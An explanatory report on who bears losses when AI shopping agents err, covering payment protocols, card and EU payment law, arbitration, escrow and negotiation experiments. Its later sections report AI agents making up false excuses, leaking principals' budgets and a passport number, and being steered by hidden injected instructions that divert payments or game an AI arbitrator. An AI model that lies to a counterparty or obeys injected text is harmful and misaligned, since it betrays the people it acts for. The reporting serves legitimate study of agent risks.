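A traveller who cannot recover the money from the hotel may seek it from the agent's provider. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that providers use contract terms to disclaim responsibility for transactions between users and merchants. A court might refuse to enforce a term that puts the whole risk on the user if it finds the term unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Confirmation prompts may protect providers better, because a traveller who approves a screen showing "$560, non-refundable" can hardly blame the agent afterwards. Providers can also keep logs of the agent's actions to help show that the user authorised a purchase.

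According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet make merchants responsible for delivery and returns and preserve existing card dispute protections. She argues that existing dispute procedures don't make clear who should pay when the user authorised the purchase, the merchant delivered it, and the agent judged badly. The noisy room is such a case, and the traveller bears the loss unless some other remedy applies.

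### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply?

One argument for making the user pay is that the traveller chose to delegate, benefits from the good deals and can set tighter limits. Hotels could also then rely on every booking. Gilbert + Tobin describe a theory by a scholar named Oliver that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is offering to accept whatever terms it produces. This would bind the traveller to the $640 room and the hotel to the $5 one. But consumers cannot inspect or repair a model, so making them pay does little to improve the agents.

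The provider can do more than the user because it sees errors across many purchases, can retrain the model or add a check in code, and can spread the losses over all its customers. But if it had to compensate users in full, they would take less care with their instructions, and the provider might make its agent ask for approval constantly. The rule also has to avoid a perverse incentive that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) credits the legal scholar Kolt with describing. If a company's liability depends on how much control it exercises over its agent, it can avoid liability by exercising less control.

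Merchants and payment firms are well placed to prevent particular errors. The hotel can refuse to sign any checkout below $420, and the wallet can block any payment above $600. Making either pay for errors it cannot detect would mostly lead it to raise prices or refuse to deal with agents.

Wagman suggests placing each loss on the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. She cites the introduction of chip cards, when the card industry made whichever party had not adopted the technology bear certain counterfeit-fraud losses, which gave companies a strong reason to upgrade. The official comment in the Colorado Revised Statutes gives a similar reason for the rule on security procedures, which is that the party that skipped the procedure was best placed to avoid the error.

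Under this principle, the wallet should clearly bear the loss on the $640 room. If one booking in a thousand exceeds its cap by $40, a working check saves an average of 4 cents per booking and costs the wallet almost nothing. The hotel should bear the loss on the $5 room, because a simple price check would have caught the error. The provider is the best candidate to bear the loss on the non-refundable room, because its software failed to copy the traveller's instruction into the mandate.

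The loss from the noisy room is harder to assign because the traveller could have mentioned being a light sleeper, the agent could have asked, and the hotel could have disclosed the noise. It may be difficult to prove which of these would have been easiest, and the provider holds much of the evidence. Investigating could easily cost more than the $110 at stake. Fixed rules for each type of failure would avoid the investigation, but they would sometimes put the loss on the wrong party and would need updating as the technology changed.

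Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take a stricter view in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should hold them to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the programs would be responsible for meeting those standards, and nobody could reduce their duties by replacing a human with software. Under this approach, the case of the $5 room would not depend on what any programmer had in mind, because a reasonable buyer would have recognised the error. The approach is less helpful for dividing a loss between the traveller and the provider, because the standards apply both to the traveller, who used the agent, and to the provider, who designed it.

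### Recording intent and requiring loyalty

Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, wants liability rules in place before disputes arise, so that insurers can price the risk. She doubts that the companies now writing the payment protocols will supply them, because each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. Legislators have not supplied them either. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

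She also proposes mandates that record not only what the agent may spend but also the user's priorities, the trade-offs the user accepts and the situations in which the agent must ask first. This would help most with the non-refundable room. If "nothing non-refundable" were in the signed record, the hotel could no longer say that it had no reason to know. A preference for quiet is harder to enforce because ordinary code cannot check it, but an arbitrator could consider it later. A fuller record also reveals more about the user, and a hotel that learns how badly the traveller wants its location can hold out for a higher price. Wagman therefore wants the parties to be able to verify the relevant limits without seeing private instructions unnecessarily.

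Wagman's third proposal is a duty of loyalty, which would have to fall on the company behind the agent. If hotels pay that company a 10 percent commission, it earns $8.50 more when the traveller books a $595 room instead of a $510 one. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases at launch, but she expects business models to change. She points to financial regulation, which requires brokers and advisers to disclose conflicts and act in the client's best interest. Article 12 of the European Law Institute's consumer rules also addresses conflicts of interest.

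A duty of loyalty would not help with the $640 or $5 rooms, which resulted from faulty software rather than divided interests. It could shift the loss on the noisy room to the provider if the agent chose that room for the commission. This would be hard to prove from one booking, because a paid recommendation can look just like an honest mistake. A regulator with access to thousands of bookings could check whether the agent chose hotels that paid commission more often than equally good ones that didn't.

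## How are disputes settled when both sides are automated?

The traveller told the agent to book only a refundable room. The agent left that condition out of the mandate and accepted a non-refundable room for $560. The trip has now fallen through, and the traveller wants the money back.

The quickest remedy is a new bargain with the hotel. If the traveller doesn't turn up, the hotel keeps the $560 but the room stays empty. If the traveller cancels early, the hotel can resell the room for $420, and a $210 refund would split that gain equally. The two agents could agree on this in seconds without deciding who was at fault. The traveller's agent should ask for the refund before it cancels, because once the hotel has the room back, it has no reason to pay.

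If the hotel refuses, the traveller can turn to the card issuer, the agent's provider, an arbitrator or a court, and all of them will want evidence.

### Which records exist, and who holds them

| Record | Who holds it | What it proves here |
|---|---|---|
| Chat between traveller and agent | The agent's provider, and perhaps the traveller | The traveller asked for a refundable room |
| Open Checkout Mandate | Shopping agent and hotel | The signed limits don't mention refunds |
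| Closed Checkout Mandate, with the hotel's signed checkout | Shopping agent and hotel | The agent accepted a non-refundable room at $560 |
| Checkout Receipt | Shopping agent and hotel | The hotel accepted the order |
| Payment Mandates and Payment Receipt | Shopping agent, wallet, payment processor and sometimes the card network | The payment was within the $600 limit and went through |
| Messages between the two agents | Whoever logged them | What the hotel's agent said about refunds |

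AP2 sets out how to check its records in a dispute:

1. Verify the Checkout Mandate as the hotel should have done, including the signatures and every signed constraint.
2. Recompute the hash of the hotel's signed checkout instead of trusting the hash in the mandate.
3. Verify the Payment Mandate against that hash, to show that the payment was for this booking.
4. Confirm that each receipt contains the hash of the mandate it answers.

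Every check passes in this dispute, which weakens the traveller's case. According to the specification, records that pass can serve as evidence of what the user and each of the other parties saw. But the traveller saw only the limits signed on Monday, not the checkout. The only record that clearly supports the traveller is the chat, which is outside AP2.

The card issuer may not see the important records either, because AP2 expects the shopping agent or the hotel to supply the Checkout Mandate. The specification says it would be very useful to retrieve records automatically by the payment's transaction identifier, but it leaves retrieval and dispute resolution to others. It also leaves to others how long records must be kept, so a hotel could delete its copies after a month without breaking any AP2 rule.

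Fortune (2026) outlines a fuller system in which the retailer, the payment service and the agent's provider each keep a tamper-evident record under the same task reference. The provider would keep both the user's instruction and the rule the user approved. In this case, comparing the two would show that the agent had dropped the refund condition.

### Why chargebacks fit badly

A cardholder starts a chargeback by complaining to the bank that issued the card. As DWT's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains, US issuers reimburse the cardholder and pass the loss to the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence, and the card network decides if the two banks still disagree. The complaint has to fit one of the network's categories, and the main ones don't fit the traveller's:

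- **Unauthorised.** The traveller authorised the agent to pay, and it stayed within the $600 limit.
- **Not delivered.** The hotel held the room.
- **Not as described.** The signed checkout described the rate accurately.

Networks also accept some disputes over cancelled bookings if the merchant failed to disclose its cancellation terms properly. The hotel disclosed its terms, but only software read them, so the traveller could argue that this doesn't count as disclosure. The hotel could reasonably reply that the traveller chose to let software read them.

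Chargebacks911, which sells chargeback services, points out in *Agentic Commerce* that dispute categories were not designed for purchases that are authorised and correctly fulfilled but still contested. The Merchant Risk Council, an industry body, expects honest mistakes, confusion and buyer's remorse to cause more trouble than traditional fraud. A traveller who finds no suitable category may be tempted to tick "unauthorised", but signed mandates make that claim much easier for the hotel to defeat.

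The card networks have so far concentrated on identifying agents and assessing risk. In *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, Adams (2026) reported in September that Visa and Mastercard had released products to manage risk from agents and were working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. These measures, like EMVCo's draft framework, could help a bank recognise a purchase outside the signed limits, but the $560 booking was within those limits.

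### Credit cards, debit cards and bank transfers in the US

Federal law gives customers some rights that don't depend on the networks' categories.

| | Credit card | Debit card | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Regulation Z | Regulation E | Regulation E, for most electronic transfers from a consumer's account |
| Customer's maximum loss if a thief pays | $50 | $50 or $500 depending on how soon the customer reports it, and possibly more after 60 days | Similar to a debit card |
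| Can the customer raise a complaint about the purchase itself? | Yes, within limits | Only through a chargeback | No |

A payment isn't unauthorised merely because the agent ignored its instructions. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer use the card. An AI agent doesn't fit this example exactly, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human or an organisation. A court might treat the agent's provider as the person, or the payment as the traveller's own, but the traveller would lose either way.

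Another obstacle, according to the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), is that a transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E only if the consumer received no benefit from it, which is hard to show after keeping the goods. The firm also asks whether a consumer who was promised that the agent would not make such purchases could claim to have been tricked into handing over payment details.

Credit cards offer more protection. Under Regulation Z, a cardholder has 60 days from the statement to write to the issuer and dispute a charge for services that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The cardholder can also raise most claims against the seller with the issuer, up to the unpaid balance, if the charge exceeds $50 and the cardholder has first tried to settle with the seller. For these claims, the purchase must normally have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home.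 These rights would help a traveller whose hotel ignored a signed mandate requiring a refundable room. They add little here because the traveller has no good claim against the hotel.

### The banks' position and the Clearing House panel

At its annual conference in November 2026, The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, held a panel on how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The panel also heard that a shopping task could give software access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires.

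The attorney's rule would make the provider refund the $560, because the agent ignored the instruction "refundable only". Applying the rule requires the chat record, which the provider holds. In the EU, the traveller could demand a copy under data protection law. An American traveller might have to sue or start arbitration to get one.

Banks have meanwhile moved to avoid bearing the loss. In *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, Albu (2026) reported in October that Citi did not let third-party agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions. Bank of America was limiting access until it had worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and JPMorgan Chase planned to block agents too.

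Citi then changed its online terms in November. The new terms treat anything an outside agent does with access the customer gave it as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임* (송, 2026). US law doesn't let a bank's contract waive a consumer's rights under the statute behind Regulation E, so a customer could still argue that a hacker's payment was unauthorised. In early December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies were unfair.

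### Payment law in the EU and the UK

European law places more of the burden on the bank. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. If the customer denies consenting, the bank has to prove otherwise, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A customer who was not fraudulent or grossly negligent loses at most €50. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 contain similar rules with a £35 limit. Banks can't contract out of these protections with consumers, so a term like Citi's would have much less effect.

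The directive also gives a customer eight weeks to reclaim an authorised card payment if the authorisation did not state the exact amount and the charge was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. An open mandate for up to $600 does not state the exact amount, although a bank could argue that the agent's closed mandate did. The traveller would fail the second condition anyway, because someone who signs for up to $600 should expect a charge of $560. The traveller's complaint is about the refund terms, which this rule does not cover.

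Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, British credit card customers can also hold the card issuer as well as the seller liable for misrepresentation or breach of contract, if the item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. If the hotel's agent had called the room refundable, the traveller could claim the money from the issuer. The right can fail if an intermediary takes the payment, so it may depend on whether the agent's provider pays the hotel directly.

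Consumers in the EU and the UK can also cancel many online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, but not hotel bookings for specific dates.

### The Legal Context Protocol

In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for recording the terms that govern a deal between agents. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* argues that payment systems show what someone paid and identity systems show who acted, but neither supplies the terms, the governing law or the procedure for disputes.

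A seller publishes a small file at a fixed address on its website. The draft text of the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only one field in it, a link to a downloadable copy of the terms. The seller can add more:

- **A hash of the terms.** Each side keeps a copy of the terms, and the hash goes into the payment record. Neither can later substitute a different version.
- **A demand for signed acceptance.** The buyer's agent signs the hash, the details of the deal and the time.
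- **A route for disputes.** The file names the arbitration rules, the place and a contact, and can include an address where software files a claim.

Under the Legal Context Protocol, the buyer's own policy, not the protocol, sets the price above which a person must approve a purchase. In the protocol's *Appendix A*, a company lets its agent sign alone below $10,000, so a $25,000 annual commitment goes to an employee first. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes the protocol as halting high-value purchases until a person signs off. But the American Arbitration Association describes it as an audit trail that neither slows nor blocks a deal, so any pause comes from the buyer's own software.

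The Legal Context Protocol's *In Practice* works through a hypothetical dispute. A hospital group's agent buys an MRI scanner for $185,000, and the German manufacturer ships a model worth $95,000. The hospital group files its claim under the rules named in the terms and submits the signed checkout and six negotiation messages as evidence. The arbitrator orders the manufacturer to deliver the right scanner or refund the price and pay $15,000 in damages. The New York Convention, a treaty under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, makes the award enforceable in Germany and more than 170 other countries.

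In the traveller's dispute, by contrast, the record would mostly help the hotel, because it would prove that the agent had signed terms stating "non-refundable". The AAA acknowledges in *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that the protocol does not solve model mistakes or problems of agent authority. It would have helped the traveller more if the agent's policy software had checked the published terms against a "refundable only" rule before booking and refused to sign.

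The legal effect of the simplest version is also uncertain. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* states that no binding authority settles whether a principal accepts published terms when its agent goes ahead with a purchase. Consumer protection law can also override the terms. Under EU law, for example, a consumer might not be bound by an arbitration clause buried in a hotel's standard conditions.

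There is little evidence so far that the protocol is being used. The launch announcement, reprinted in Cejvan's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026), lists seventeen founding contributors besides the AAA and Integra Ledger, including Google, IBM and Wayfair. In their statements, the contributors express support and describe plans, but none reports a live transaction or a dispute.

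### Escrow held by code

Escrow changes who holds the money during an argument. With a program as the escrow agent, the $560 booking could work like this:

1. The traveller's agent deposits $560 in stablecoins with a program that neither side can alter.
2. On the check-in date, the hotel's system reports that the room is ready, which is the condition for payment.
3. A challenge period of 48 hours begins.
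4. If nobody objects, the program pays the hotel. If the traveller objects, the money stays where it is until someone decides.

The program can read a clock and its own balance, but it can't detect whether the room was ready or clean. The hotel's booking system could report those facts, but the hotel has an interest in the answer. An outside data service (an "oracle") is more neutral, though few would have data on the state of one hotel room. The parties can name an arbitrator in advance to decide contested facts. In one common arrangement, the traveller, the hotel and the arbitrator hold one key each, and any two keys release the money. The traveller and the hotel can then settle without the arbitrator, who can't take the money alone.

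If objecting is free, every traveller with regrets will object, so the program can require a deposit that the loser forfeits. If the deposit is $140 and a traveller gains $560 by winning, objecting is worthwhile on average only when the probability of winning, p, satisfies 560p > 140(1 − p), or p > 20 percent. A larger deposit discourages more weak claims, but also more honest claims that are hard to prove.

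Escrow protects the traveller well against a hotel that takes the money and withholds the room. It helps much less with the refund terms, because a program that follows the signed checkout will pay the hotel. Escrow also makes the hotel wait weeks for its money. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* suggests escrow for high-value deals. For large numbers of small payments, where a dispute would cost more than it recovers, it suggests software that compares what was promised with what was delivered, before or around payment.

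Stablecoin payments make the choice more urgent because they have no chargeback. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), the AAA's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman discuss how arbitration is becoming more important as commerce moves to irreversible payments.

### Could software be the arbitrator?

A human arbitrator's fee could easily exceed $560, so automation is attractive for small claims. *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, an internet draft by Kotecha, proposes a machine-readable procedure that would resolve disputes between agents in days. Automation is also attractive when there are many claims. If a faulty update made an agent drop the refund condition from 10,000 mandates, the travellers would have $5.6 million at stake in nearly identical claims. McCormack and Hoffman expect such repeated errors to lead to class actions, which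 might suit these claims better than 10,000 separate arbitrations.

A commentary on UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting finds some legal support for automating steps in an arbitration. An agreement to arbitrate is a contract, and steps such as sending notices and scheduling hearings perform that contract. The Model Law protects automated performance, so a court in a country that has enacted it should not reject those steps merely because software took them.

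The argument does not extend to the decision itself, because an arbitrator's power to decide comes partly from arbitration law, which the Model Law does not change. According to the commentary, awards made entirely by machines fall outside the Model Law. Mandatory rules also entitle the parties to equal treatment and a fair chance to present their case.

These objections affect whether the winner gets paid. Under the New York Convention, a court can refuse to enforce an award if the loser could not present its case, if the procedure departed from what the parties agreed, or if enforcement would violate public policy. A hotel that lost a case decided by a language model could raise all three grounds. Some countries go further. French law, for example, allows only natural persons to arbitrate domestic cases. The AAA's AI arbitrator, built for construction disputes decided on documents alone,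 avoids much of this problem because a human arbitrator reviews its reasoning and can change the outcome before the decision is final.

The parties' agents could also game an AI judge. The judge has to read what both sides submit, so a hotel could hide an instruction in its evidence, much as Debi and colleagues hid one in a product description. An agent could also test different wordings of a bad claim on a copy of the judge's model. Suppose each wording independently has a 2 percent chance of fooling the judge. After 100 attempts, the agent has an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of having found one that works, and it can then file only that version. A provider or hotel chain with thousands of disputes has far more reason to do this than one traveller does.

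Ordinary code can check the signatures and limits, which leaves less for the model to decide. Keeping the exact model secret makes it harder for the parties to rehearse arguments against it, but also makes it harder for the loser to challenge the decision. Human review catches some manipulation, provided the reviewer reads the original evidence and not just the model's summary.

### What still needs a person

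| Step | What software can do now | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a settlement | Bargain within set limits | Setting the limits |
| Checking mandates and receipts | All of it | Nothing, if the records are complete |
| Gathering evidence | Fetch records from systems that allow it | Demanding chats and logs that a company won't release |
| Filing a claim | Prepare it, and submit it where the forum accepts electronic claims | Confirming that it is true |
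| Releasing escrow | Pay if nobody objects | Deciding contested facts |
| Deciding the case | Draft a reasoned decision | Reviewing it and taking responsibility |
| Collecting the money | Move funds already in escrow | Obtaining a court order against other assets |

For the $560 booking, the software can finish its part within minutes, and its findings favour the hotel. The traveller's best remaining claim is against the agent's provider, in small claims court or whatever forum the provider's terms allow. The traveller would cite the chat as evidence. The provider would reply that the trusted surface displayed the mandate on Monday without a refund condition, and that the traveller signed it. A person would then have to decide whether an ordinary user should have noticed that the condition was missing.

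## Do agents get their principals a fair deal?

If the traveller's agent reveals the $600 limit, the price can rise to $595 from $510, which would split the surplus equally. The deal is still authorised, valid and enforceable, and common-law courts seldom ask whether a price was fair.

One test of an agent is whether a different one would have got its principal better terms from the same counterparty. This is more practical than checking for an equal split, because nobody is entitled to one and a patient bargainer with other options usually gets more than half. Several experiments have compared agents this way.

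### An office market where only agents bargained

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran among 69 employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, without checking with anyone.

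Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants met to exchange goods for only one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The comparison between the two models therefore rests on deals that nobody carried out, although participants learned which market was real only after they had answered a survey.

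| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating of deals (4 is neutral) | 4.05, against 4.06 for Haiku |

The median price was $12, so each price gap is about a fifth of what a typical item cost. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60 and rival bidders pushed the price up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk the price down to $35.

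Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the model changed prices. The fairness ratings support the conclusion. However, of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This is inconclusive, because that split could easily occur if people chose at random or if three-quarters of the population preferred the stronger agent.

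Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and the gap disappeared once Anthropic accounted for those asking prices. Aggressive buyers paid no less. The agents did follow instructions about style; for example, one haggled throughout as a cowboy down on his luck. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment in which employees' agents traded books, also found that the choice of model affected bargaining results more than the instructions did.

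The participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, and at least one asked for an agent that would seem nice. Companies with real money at stake would have more reason to exploit a weak agent. However, Anthropic notes that the price gap may overstate Opus's advantage, because stronger agents might have found better trading partners.

### How the models of 2025 failed

The 2025 experiment by Zhu and colleagues was a harsher test. Both agents knew a product's retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 120 percent of the retail price down to 80 percent of the wholesale cost, where the right choice was to walk away. Bargaining stopped after 30 rounds. Buyers went over budget, and four other things went wrong.

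| Failure | How often, or where |
|---|---|
| Seller sold below cost | 0.31 to 7.91 percent of negotiations, depending on the model |
| Buyer paid more than the retail price | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models, mostly with generous budgets |
| Neither agent ended hopeless talks | Most often Qwen2.5-7B as a buyer with a low budget |
| Buyer settled too early | The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller in the worst budget setting than in the best |

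A hard limit in the wallet would not prevent overpayment within the budget or early settlement. Part of the nine-point gap in the early settlement finding is arithmetic, because a buyer with a budget below the retail price can only close a deal at a discount. But in the conversations, buyers with plenty of money often accepted the first price within their budget.

Zhu and colleagues also paired DeepSeek-R1, one of their strongest bargainers, with three weaker models. When buying, the weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more than DeepSeek-R1 did, and when selling, they accepted 7 to 14 percent less. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so property sales dominate these figures.

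The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, but when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that a seller who starts at the retail price can do well by refusing to move, whereas a buyer needs a concession. The buyer also didn't know the wholesale cost, so it couldn't tell how low the seller could go. The results of Project Deal fit this explanation, since its second-hand goods had no official price and the model mattered about as much to buyers as to sellers. A hotel that publishes its room rates would have the same advantage as a seller who starts at the retail price.

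### Do newer models still reveal the limit?

Many agents do get their principals a fair deal, although the best evidence comes from models that people can download and run, not from the strongest commercial ones. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) gave 17 such models from 2025 and 2026 the same 1,435 negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and private sales. The other side followed a script, so the same move always had the same effect. If an agent revealed its principal's limit, the other side offered exactly that amount and refused to improve on it.

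An agent passed if it reached the right outcome without breaking the limit, acting without a required approval or disclosing anything confidential. The models' pass rates ranged from 6 to 75 percent. A simple rule-based program had a pass rate of 92 percent, although its design drew on knowledge of how the test worked. Across all models, 48 percent of completed deals involved at least one breach, so a high rate of agreement doesn't mean an agent is serving its principal.

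Models were better at obeying the limit than at keeping it secret. They agreed to terms beyond it in 1 to 26 percent of negotiations, but disclosed it in 2 to 80 percent. Even the best model sometimes disclosed it. In one negotiation, that model acted for a customer whose internet provider had offered a $140 credit. It asked for $165 and added that she would file a complaint if she got less than $145. The scripted provider then gave her $145.

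When principals tightened their limit partway through a negotiation, 13 percent of the deals that followed met only the old limit. For example, a traveller who lowers the maximum from $600 to $550 halfway through could still end up with a $590 room.

Liu also measured how much surplus an agent loses by revealing its limit. The rule-based program captured an average of 70 percent of the available surplus, and adding one sentence that revealed its limit cut this to zero. In the hotel booking, that would mean paying $600 instead of $474. For two of the language models, the same sentence lowered the share by 30 to 32 percentage points, or $54 to $58 of the $180 surplus in the hotel booking, when the negotiation ended in a deal both with and without the sentence.

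These are worst-case costs because the script exploits every disclosure. Liu cites work by Miceli-Barone and colleagues in which language models often failed to take advantage of a limit they knew. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents accurately worked out what the other side valued but didn't reliably use that knowledge to get better deals, and that opening offers heavily influenced the final terms. These weaknesses give the traveller little lasting protection, since a hotel could pass any figure its agent receives to ordinary pricing code.

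An agent can also reveal its limit without stating it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of a customer with a private budget of $3,000 for health insurance. Her agent raises its offers in large steps, then smaller ones, and levels off just below $3,000. A careful insurer can infer the budget from that pattern.

### Accepting the first offer

A traveller's agent that can contact many hotels should be harder to exploit, because it can reject a $595 offer and go elsewhere. This works only if the agent compares offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do so in a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. Customers' agents looked for the cheapest restaurant or building contractor that met every requirement, and the businesses' agents answered questions and sent proposals.

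Every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it in 60 to 100 percent of cases. Even in the most balanced result, GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, the model picked the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. This does the customer no harm when the offers are equally good, but if hotels learn that agents behave this way, a hotel gains more by replying faster than by cutting its price.

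More choice also made the results worse. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists fill an agent's working memory with poor matches, and that the bias toward early proposals then favors them. These models are all old by late-2026 standards, so the size of the effect may have changed.

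### Hard bargaining, false statements and manipulation

A hotel's agent can get $595 by bargaining well, by lying or by interfering with how the traveller's agent decides. The traveller loses the same amount in each case, but only bargaining well is ordinary competition. Liu's tests included versions of all three tactics. The last column compares each tactic with a cooperative counterparty.

| Type | In the hotel booking | Tactic in Liu's test | Change in pass rate |
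|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled bargaining | The hotel opens high and concedes slowly | A poor opening offer and slow concessions | −7 points |
| Misrepresentation | "This price ends tonight", when it doesn't | A false deadline | No significant change |
| Misrepresentation | "$595 is final, and no manager can change it" | A false final offer, often with a false claim that no appeal is possible | −9 points |
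| Manipulation | Text in a message instructs the agent to accept | An injected instruction | −12 points |

In the third tactic, institutions also ignored the agent's evidence until the agent appealed, so the lie alone didn't cause the whole drop. Agents appealed in only 56 percent of these cases. In one example of injection, Gemma-4-12B disclosed a customer's passport number and home address in response to a message disguised as an automated compliance check.

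The boundary between bargaining and lying is not always clear. "We can't go below $550" is false if the hotel's floor is $420, but the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers don't ordinarily treat a negotiator's stated price position as a statement of fact. "Only one room is left" is a statement of fact, and the traveller's agent might rely on it. A hidden instruction contains no claim about the room, so the law of misrepresentation fits it poorly.

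Bansal and colleagues let businesses add fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions to their descriptions, and found that models varied widely in how susceptible they were. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. The fake awards and reviews also influenced the two small models. Sellers' agents can be manipulated too. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) recounts how employees persuaded an AI shopkeeper to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

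An agent may also make false statements without being asked to. In Project Deal, one agent claimed it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. That was harmless in a conversation about borrowing a dog for a day. But if a hotel's agent invented a rival guest, the hotel could face a misrepresentation claim, even if it had told the agent to be honest.

### Deals that would not otherwise happen

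Using an agent can be worthwhile even for a principal who gets a small share of the surplus. Suppose bargaining over the room would take the traveller and the hotel's manager an hour each, and each values that hour at $100. Bargaining would cost them $200 in total, more than the $180 surplus they could share, so neither bothers. If the hotel's published price is $620, the room stays empty. If each side can use an agent for $1, bargaining leaves $178 to share. Even if the agents agree on $595, the traveller ends up $4 better off than without them.

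An agent can save its principal transaction costs, the time and money spent on finding, negotiating and enforcing a deal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend partly on how users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort saved, so people may accept a somewhat worse price to avoid haggling. The average deal in Project Deal was worth about $22, and few people would spend an evening negotiating over that amount. One participant ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned, but 46 percent of participants said they would pay for such a service. They were enthusiasts, though, and had been given the money they spent.

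Agents can also find out things that no website lists. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a customer's agent could ask a restaurant about parking or live music. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did worse, but still better than picking the cheapest restaurant with the right menu without checking anything else.

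But agents will also negotiate deals that people would have made anyway. A traveller who could have booked at a published price of $510 loses $85 if their agent negotiates a price of $595. Published prices protect poor bargainers because everyone pays the same, and that protection weakens if agents make individual haggling easy again. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect markets of agents to make new kinds of coordination possible but warn that they could also increase inequality. People who can afford only a weak agent would be the most likely to lose out.

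### What could make the bargaining fairer?

An agent can't disclose a limit it hasn't been given, so the traveller could give the negotiating model a limit of $480 and keep the $600 figure in separate code. If the model disclosed its limit and the hotel charged exactly that, the traveller would still keep $120 of the surplus. If the hotel refused to go below $510, the model would report back, and the code or the traveller could raise the limit. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, buyers with smaller budgets got bigger discounts, which offers some indirect support for this approach, but none of these studies tested a hidden limit directly. The approach would fail if the code raised the limit predictably, because the hotel's agent would learn to wait.

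Randomising an agent's offers makes it harder to infer its principal's limit from the pattern of concessions. In tests reported in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, randomising reduced the accuracy of these inferences by 43 to 50 percent, and 90 percent of negotiations still succeeded.

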